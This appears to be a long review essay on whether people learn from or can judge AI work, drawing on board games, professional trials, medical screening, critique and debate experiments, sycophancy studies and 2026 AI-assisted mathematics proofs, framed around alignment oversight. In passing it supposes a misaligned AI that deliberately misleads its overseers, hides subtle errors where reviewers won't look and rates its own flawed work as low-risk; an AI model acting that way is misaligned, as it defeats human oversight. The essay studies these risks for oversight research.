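Board games provide the longest record of people learning from machines that outperform them. After DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began to study with programs of similar strength. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, and found that after such programs appeared, players made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. The players made these moves without AI help, so their own play had improved, though some of the improvement could be memorised openings. Shin and colleagues also used a Go program to judge the moves, which would favour players who had learned to imitate Go programs.

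The gains in chess were smaller. Yao cites work by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. An 11-point advantage raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 50 to about 51.6 per cent. Lower-rated players made most of the gains, and ratings at world-champion level stayed flat.

People who play against a computer have to work out its strategies for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach them directly. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never studied human games. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving positions of that kind. The sample was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice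 with an unfamiliar type of puzzle. But the result suggests that a superhuman system can be used to teach people something no human teacher knew, which is close to what proponents of amplification hope for.

This kind of learning is easier in chess and Go than it would be in alignment. Players lose games when they act on bad ideas, so they soon find out whether they have understood what they learned from the machine. Tournament rules also ban computer help, so players have a strong reason to learn from computers instead of relying on them to choose moves. A researcher who publishes an AI's argument without understanding it faces no such penalty, at least until someone asks a difficult question about it.

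### Experienced professionals

Most of these trials tested pupils, students or people doing exercises for pay, so a trial with patent lawyers is more relevant to expert researchers. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) registered a plan to give some lawyers a specialised AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims while the others worked as usual. According to the newsletter The Signal, the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. In a final task without AI, the lawyers who had used the tool did better than the others by 0.32 standard deviations.

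This is the best result for retained ability in any trial with professionals, because the lawyers' own skill improved. The gain was concentrated among senior lawyers, at 0.45 standard deviations, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. Yao adds that juniors with AI had either good or poor scores more often than juniors in the control group, and that Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Senior lawyers can presumably see why a suggested wording is better and remember it for next time, whereas juniors may see only that it is different. The trial divided 133 people by both seniority and access to AI, so a second trial could show quite a different split.

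Some evidence also suggests that less experienced people can keep some of what they gain. Law students at the University of Minnesota who used AI to pull together legal materials did better when they later had to apply the rules without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The later task concerned the same materials, though, so they may have had a better grasp of the case rather than more legal skill. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks were more structured than many real ones and that the long-term effects are unknown. In a call centre, Yao notes, workers who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Some of that improvement may come from more time in the job.

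Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants without technical training do data science, but they lost that ability when the AI was taken away. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton".

The most worrying figures about experts come from a medical study with a weaker design. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. The details here come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and only procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas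 in about 39 more patients.

These doctors already had the skill, so this would be a loss of skill rather than a failure to learn it. But no comparison group carried on without AI, and the patients may have changed between the two periods. Once doctors have an AI, they may use it on the patients most likely to have growths. The remaining patients would then have fewer growths to find, even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The same kind of selection biased METR's second trial, where developers withheld the tasks on which AI would help most. Budzyń's result is worth taking seriously mainly because the loss, if real, happened within months to people with long experience.

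A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for beginners. Doctors who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

Yao's own study has far more people but even less control over what they did. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so he or she looked for signs of it in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly tended to improve slightly more slowly, with gains about 6 per cent below the average. Among those who had reached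 elite contests that prohibit AI, Yao found no significant penalty. In one of those contests, among teams whose members had started competitive programming in the AI era, those that had moved further towards this pattern tended to score higher.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI, let through the people who use it to practise and weed out those who use it to avoid practising. That fits the patent lawyers. However, very good programmers solve problems at the first attempt anyway, so the best teams might show this pattern without any help from AI.

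Surveys are even weaker evidence. Shen and Tamkin cite two. Gerlich (2025) found that people who use AI often tend to be worse at critical thinking and to hand over more of their thinking to tools. Respondents in Lee and colleagues (2025) reported putting in less mental effort when using AI. Neither survey can establish that AI was the cause, because people who dislike hard thinking may be more attracted to AI. Lower effort also doesn't imply lower ability, since people use tools largely to save effort.

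### From short trials to alignment research

Experts can miss out on learning too, because research keeps requiring them to work in subjects that are new to them. An alignment researcher may need a new software library one month and an unfamiliar branch of statistics the next. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were in this position, and years of experience with Python did not make up for what they failed to learn about Trio. The patent lawyers, by contrast, were improving at work they already did every day. The two trials suggest that experts have most to gain from AI in their own speciality and most to lose when they use it to get through a subject they don't know, which may be the opposite of how people prefer to use it.

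Motivation should help researchers. Most of them want to understand their subject, whereas an online participant paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems mainly wants to finish. A small effect after ten minutes might fade as people learn to use AI well, or it might grow over years of skipped practice. The longest randomized trial, by Oreopoulos and Low, lasted two years, but its pupils seldom used the AI. The trial at 19 universities lasted three semesters, and teachers planned how students would use AI.

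None of the trials tested how well people choose research problems or tell a promising line of work from a dead end. Researchers probably acquire this judgment by pursuing their own ideas for months and finding out why those ideas fail. If an AI now does most of that work, junior researchers will see many more results but have fewer failures of their own to learn from. The damage might not show until they have to lead projects.

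### Whether lost skill matters if the AI stays

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, and what a researcher can do without AI may matter just as little if the AI is always there. Yao accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless when AI is both available and reliable, but argues that it becomes harmful where the AI is absent or makes mistakes.

For most researchers, losing access to AI is a less serious problem than AI mistakes, since outages are short and there are several competing models. But better AI can make up even for a researcher who has become worse at catching mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 5 serious errors in every 100 pieces of work and a researcher catches 60 per cent of them, so 2 get through. After some years of relying on AI, the researcher catches only 40 per cent. If the AI still makes 5 errors, 3 now get through. But if it has improved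 and makes only 3, then 1.8 get through, slightly fewer than before the researcher's decline.

That calculation is reassuring for ordinary programming but less so for alignment, because it assumes that the errors are accidents and that the remaining ones are no harder to spot. A more capable AI will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves the subtle ones. If an AI is misleading its overseers on purpose, there is no reason to expect it to do so less often as it becomes more capable, and it may get better at picking places where they won't look. In that case, the researcher's ability to notice errors matters most when the AI's record makes it seem unnecessary.

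Some skills are much safer to lose than others. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise an AI that writes code. The AI group fell behind on these skills.

Competitive programmers and chess players keep such skills partly because they know they will have to perform without a machine. Alignment teams could create a similar occasion by having researchers review a handful of proposals without AI every few months. A colleague would plant flaws in some of the proposals, and the researchers would record what they found before seeing an AI's review of the same proposals. This would take a few days a year and produce a record, which nobody yet has, of whether people who do alignment research with AI are getting better or worse at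 finding mistakes on their own.

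## Experiments on human judgment with AI advice

Alignment researchers will usually have an AI to consult when they review a proposal, and the proposal will often come from an AI. So it matters how well people judge with AI advice, especially when that advice is wrong.

### Pairs against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so that it could test for both uplift and complementarity.

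The experiments used different scales, so each result was converted to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if human-AI pairs average 72 on a test, the AI alone averages 75 and the standard deviation is 13, *g* is −3/13, or about −0.23. The average *g* across the experiments was also −0.23 when pairs were compared with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

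| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when making something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

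AI help usually improved people's performance, but on average the stronger partner alone, whether human or AI, did better than the pair. This comparison is slightly biased against pairs, because the higher of two measured scores tends to have benefited from luck.

Human-AI pairs did relatively well at creating things, such as texts and images. The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results involved creating something, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can supply the idea for a picture or document and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Writing an alignment proposal is a creation task, but judging whether it would work is a decision task, the kind on which pairs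 did worse.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying for the long run. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55 per cent of the reviews right alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI got by itself. They got 81 per cent of the birds right alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the AI's help worked better with birds because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, people's ability to judge when to overrule AI will become less adequate as it overtakes them on more tasks.

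*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that newer systems made better partners. A larger update gives this idea little support. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. They estimate an uplift of 0.53 from 420 papers. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

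The agents could have made mistakes that the small human checks missed. The update also excludes work that had not passed peer review, so many of the models it covers are probably old. But it shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis, and its results are in the same direction. Human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work, though the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways too.

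Some people working with an AI do outperform both the AI alone and their own unaided judgment. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two working alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment when the adviser's confidence made this distinction more reliably.

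### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest positive result comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI first sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

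| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) emphasises a 12 per cent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

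Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Some of the other 65 might have appeared later, and some might never have harmed anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, finding more cancers with much less work and no more false alarms is a large practical gain.

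The trial tested several features together, so it can't show which mattered most. The division of labour probably helped, since the AI directed radiologists' attention to the images most likely to need it. The AI was also a specialist system, trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and at least one of them read each image.

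Giving doctors AI predictions isn't enough by itself to improve their diagnoses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists did not improve on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis from written cases, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

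The Swedish trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it shows that AI helped radiologists but not whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. In a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI alone found 0.98 times as many, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The intervals overlap, so the radiologist's contribution to detection may have been small.

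Alignment teams could copy the sorting step and give risky-looking AI work to two reviewers and the rest to one. But this relies on the AI sorting honestly. There was no reason to expect the mammography system to hide tumours, whereas a misaligned AI could rate its own work as low-risk to conceal a flaw. Developers could use a separate AI to do the sorting, but they would need evidence that it doesn't share the first AI's aims or blind spots.

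### Critiques and debates

In scalable oversight, AI helps people check AI work. One method uses written critiques. An AI produces some work, a second AI lists possible flaws, and a person checks them before accepting or rejecting the work. This extends the idea that checking work is easier than producing it, because the person only has to confirm flaws, not find them.

In early tests at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead readers. But the results suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques.

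Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The people therefore contributed mainly by throwing out false alarms, which saves time but doesn't help with a serious flaw that the AI has missed.

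In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite assigned answers to a question, replying to each other over several rounds. A person then decides which answer is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let the judge reach the truth about something they couldn't have worked out alone.

The best-known test is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not see. AI debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges who heard a debate chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who heard a single AI adviser argue for one of the answers and 60 per cent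 for those who had no help.

Later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments from 2026 with 507 people on little-known technologies, in which about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject.

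| Experiment | With debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, story questions | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, technologies | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The gains were much smaller without the hidden story, which had given debaters information that judges lacked and a way to prove what it contained. The 58 per cent in the last row is only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised this to 65 per cent, but letting the judges talk to one another after the debate did not help.

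The results for the single adviser look worse than those for ordinary AI advice would, because the experimenters had it argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would score 50 per cent, but the same judge would score 90 per cent with an adviser that was right nine times in ten, which is better than any result in the table. These experiments are a better guide to advisers that can't be trusted than to ordinary ones. In Rahman's experiment, judges who had started out right ended up wrong in 71 of the 140 sessions in which the adviser argued against them. The adviser corrected the judge in 62 of the 83 sessions in which the judge started out wrong and the adviser was right.

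Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive AIs by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, this made judgments more accurate after debates but less accurate after advice from a single adviser, because the wrong arguments improved more than the right ones. More generally, training an AI on human approval can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct, though a debate at least has an opponent that gains by exposing a bad argument.

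People may not be the best judges of debates either. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer about 85 per cent of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people did after reading one. The comparison favours the models, because the researchers had selected many of the people for their false beliefs. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 per cent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's to 79 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance.

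It is also unclear how long any such method will keep working. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight in games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### People who judge AI work

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment in which people rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of several people judged 80.6 per cent correctly.

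The AI checker was unsure about 280 sentences. People judged 71 per cent of these correctly, compared with about 61 per cent for the AI. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when people could also see the web evidence the AI had collected, so the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

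The kind of help made a large difference. People who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Also showing people the verdict, with either its reasons or a confidence score, led them to accept the AI's mistakes. A one-round debate did not help.

In a later round, the raters had become more skilled, and unaided individuals rated 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1. Evidence from the AI no longer improved ratings of the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those ratings worse. It is encouraging that people learned, but a tool that helps a newcomer to alignment could therefore hold back the same person a year later.

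The experiment in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an alignment researcher's work. It used 3,957 problems, many about AI behaviour, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Three people voted on each problem. Their votes were right on 62.5 per cent of the problems and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent, but the people and the model made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78 per cent.

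Other raters had help from an AI. Some saw its three most likely answers in random order, with reasons for each. Others worked through the problem in parts, many of which the AI had already filled in. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 and 64.5 per cent.

That average includes a serious loss on the roughly 1,370 problems that Sonnet got wrong. The unaided votes were right on about 500 of those, but the votes of people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers were right on only about 280. These people made up for the loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right. The pattern was much the same for people who used the other tool, which relied on a Gemini model. On dangerous plans that spelled out what the agent would do, accuracy fell from about 90 per cent without help to 81 and 85 per cent with the two kinds of help.

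Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the drop. If AI help did cause the drop, it removed much of the reason for having people check the AI, and a company that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice.

They also tried to recover the missing 13 points by automatically choosing between human and AI answers, as Jain and colleagues had done. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using the better source. Jain's rule used a well-calibrated confidence score, but the confidence scores in this experiment didn't separate right from wrong answers well enough. However, human errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than another AI's errors did, so a person might give a more useful second opinion than a second model.

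### Wrong advice and flattering advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the early conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

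When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so participants had not learned to tell the two apart.

The researchers chose hard questions. Students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Specialists would know more about questions in their own field, and participants who enjoy hard thinking resisted persuasion best, which is encouraging for alignment researchers. But experts do little better than guess on many alignment questions, and they would almost never be told the right answer after each conversation.

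Flattery was the approach most closely associated with successful persuasion. The correlation may not be causal, because the AI may have flattered people who were already wavering. Flattery is one part of sycophancy, which also includes agreeing with users and leaving out awkward facts.

An AI can raise people's confidence by leaving out facts, even if everything it says is true. Suppose someone has to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers. The rule is that the numbers increase, but the person guesses that they increase by two each time. An agreeable AI offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. This fits both the rule and the guess, whereas 3, 7, 40 would have shown that the guess was wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. People who talked to an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average.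 Users of an agreeable AI missed evidence against their ideas that randomly chosen sequences would have given them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a much broader trial with more reassuring results. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, including investment choices, stock-market forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

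People with opposite leanings who talked to an AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not, though most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the conversations to push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Confidence also rose.

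Agreeable AI can make people both more certain and slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful facts from the AI and allowed for its bias. People's choices converged more when the AI gave more facts or more opposing arguments. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than having no AI. Participants also found that version less useful and were somewhat less willing to use it again, so demand for flattery may be limited.

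In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the AI often knew something the participant didn't, whereas in the number task the user needed a counterexample, which an agreeable AI may not offer. A researcher who asks an AI about a favourite proposal often needs counterarguments too, because they already know the arguments for it. They would probably learn more by asking for the strongest case against the proposal, or by presenting it as someone else's work.

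How users feel and even their average score are unreliable measures of an adviser. Users of the deliberately misleading assistant in the forecasting experiment still beat the control group on average. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time.

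### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments that measured accuracy needed questions with known answers. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 sets of problems and rejected many because the answers were unreliable or the AI already did too well. They required at least 90 per cent of the answers in a set to be right, which could still leave nearly 400 wrong answers among the 3,957. If the answer key is wrong, a person who makes the same mistake is scored as having corrected the AI, so the benefit of human judgment could be smaller than it appears.

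Researchers sometimes test human judgment with AI advice by "sandwiching", an approach Ajeya Cotra described in 2021. Non-experts use AI to answer questions they couldn't answer alone, and experts who know the answers then mark the results. The non-experts stand in for future supervisors of superhuman AI. This is a sensible way to compare oversight methods, and a method that fails in these experiments is unlikely to work on harder problems.

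Success is harder to interpret. The judge in Khan's debates could rely on genuine quotations from a story that settled the question, but open alignment questions, such as whether a training method will remain safe in a much more capable system, have neither an answer key nor a text like that. A debater might also offer an argument with so many steps that its opponent rates it as almost certainly flawed but can't find the mistake. The judge would then have to choose between two systems that both express confidence, without being able to check either one's claims.

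Khan and colleagues could tell that a more persuasive adviser was doing harm only because they knew the correct answers. The adviser would have seemed to be improving to anyone who didn't know the answers, because judges accepted its arguments more often. An alignment team that relies on its own approval of an AI's arguments has the same problem. The team could test its judgment by planting flaws in some of the proposals, but only for the kinds of flaws that people already know how to plant.

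## Case reports from mathematics

AI helped settle several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. Experts worked for days or weeks on questions that other experts had failed to answer for years, so these cases resemble alignment research more than a 13-minute exercise with fractions does. None of the cases has a control group, but they show how skilled people and AI systems divided up real research.

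### Four results from 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) collects checks of the proof by Rubinstein and others.

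A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable joining a group of towns. Computer scientists already had a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without randomness was slower by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. The gain is theoretical, but the problem had been open for decades.

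The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. In an example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the polynomial is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of x₃ is 0.01. According to the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value and *d* is its degree, however many bits there are. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture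 with its own research system and an unreleased Anthropic model.

A counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that this holds for any two different inputs, however far apart they are. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

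| Result | Chose the problem | Set the approach | Found the key idea | Checked the proof | Explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge, with Claude | Alpöge at first, then mostly Claude | Lean (a proof checker), run by many people | Unfinished in late November |
| Minimum spanning trees | The three authors, presumably | AI | AI | The three authors | The three authors |
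| Aaronson-Ambainis | PSI | PSI's AI system | PSI's AI system | Lean and outside experts | Four outside experts, with AI |
| Jacobian conjecture | Unclear | Unclear | Fable | Anyone, by hand | Tao and others |

### Amplified, delegated or learned afterwards

Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had learned a wide range of tools to prepare. By his account, he wanted to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he led the search to a comparable situation in the full problem. This early work was amplification, but the later work was closer to delegation. Claude went on to supply much of the technical argument, some of it in areas where Alpöge is not an expert, and he released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it.

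It is harder to tell how much the proof depended on Alpöge's guidance. Choosing which analogy to pursue takes research judgment, and a poor choice could have wasted the whole effort. But Alpöge thinks he may have introduced some strange choices into the argument, and he expects other people to find much shorter proofs. His guidance may have made the proof possible, or Claude might have found a simpler one without it.

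The spanning-tree result is the clearest case of delegation. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra). They then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the argument. This is roughly how automated alignment research is supposed to work. It is encouraging that three specialists could check an idea they hadn't come up with, though a safety proposal would be harder to check than a proof.

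PSI also delegated the proof to its system, which had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of the run and later improved the result twice. The proof draws heavily on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, but apparently no person put those ideas together.

Four researchers outside the company, at Stanford and MIT, also learned from the proof. They had proved a special case of the conjecture in August, and they used Anthropic's public models to study the proof and write an exposition for other experts, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). Their version gives weaker numerical bounds than the original because they left out refinements that would have hidden the main ideas. Like the senior patent lawyers who improved after using a drafting tool, they already knew the subject well enough to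 learn from what the AI had produced.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he announced the result. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he believed it anyway because a computer had checked it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He adds that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

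With the Jacobian conjecture, nobody has to trust either the AI or an expert. The counterexample sends three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The third of its formulas is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃,

which gives 0 for the first input and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. The other two formulas take a few more lines, and a short calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

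That arithmetic shows that the conjecture is false but little else, and it gives no hint of how anyone could have thought of the example. The determinant could have had 1,329 nonconstant terms, and all of them cancel, which Tao says looks like "a massive miracle". After someone else had explained the example geometrically, Tao worked out a version that needs little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible, which he calls a digestion exercise. This is a good example of a person learning from an AI's result afterwards, but it took deliberate work by one of the world's leading mathematicians.

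### Successes without a comparison group

These cases became known because the AI succeeded. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, which would be a far more impressive record if it had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was not among the results, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If he was right, at least one failure went unreported, and there were probably many more.

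The accounts of who did what also come mostly from the people involved, and they don't always agree. PSI credits its research system with finding the proof. Blanc and colleagues credit David Turturean, who used that system. Aaronson congratulates Turturean, a colleague, PSI and Claude, and doesn't know how much PSI's software added to what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has some reason to credit it. Khanna, Putterman and Song had more to gain by claiming the ideas for themselves, which makes their statement easier to believe.

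Nobody knows what the same mathematicians would have done in the same weeks without AI, or what the AI would have done without them. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture given some more years. If he is right, AI sped up a result that people would have reached without it.

On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the 1970s. From the little he understood at that point, Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. This gives a little evidence about how much the AI contributed, because if two rival teams get similar proofs from different AI systems, the particular people giving the instructions probably mattered less than they would have in the past.

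A better test would start from a fixed list of open problems. Researchers could randomly assign some to an AI alone and others to the same AI working with a mathematician, then publish the failures as well as the successes. This would measure complementarity in the cases where it is now hardest to judge. The test would need a great many problems, because most would probably go unsolved in both groups.

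### How people can accept a proof they can't follow

Mathematicians normally accept a proof because they or other mathematicians have read it. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines long, but within a day experts were confident that it was correct. They relied on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

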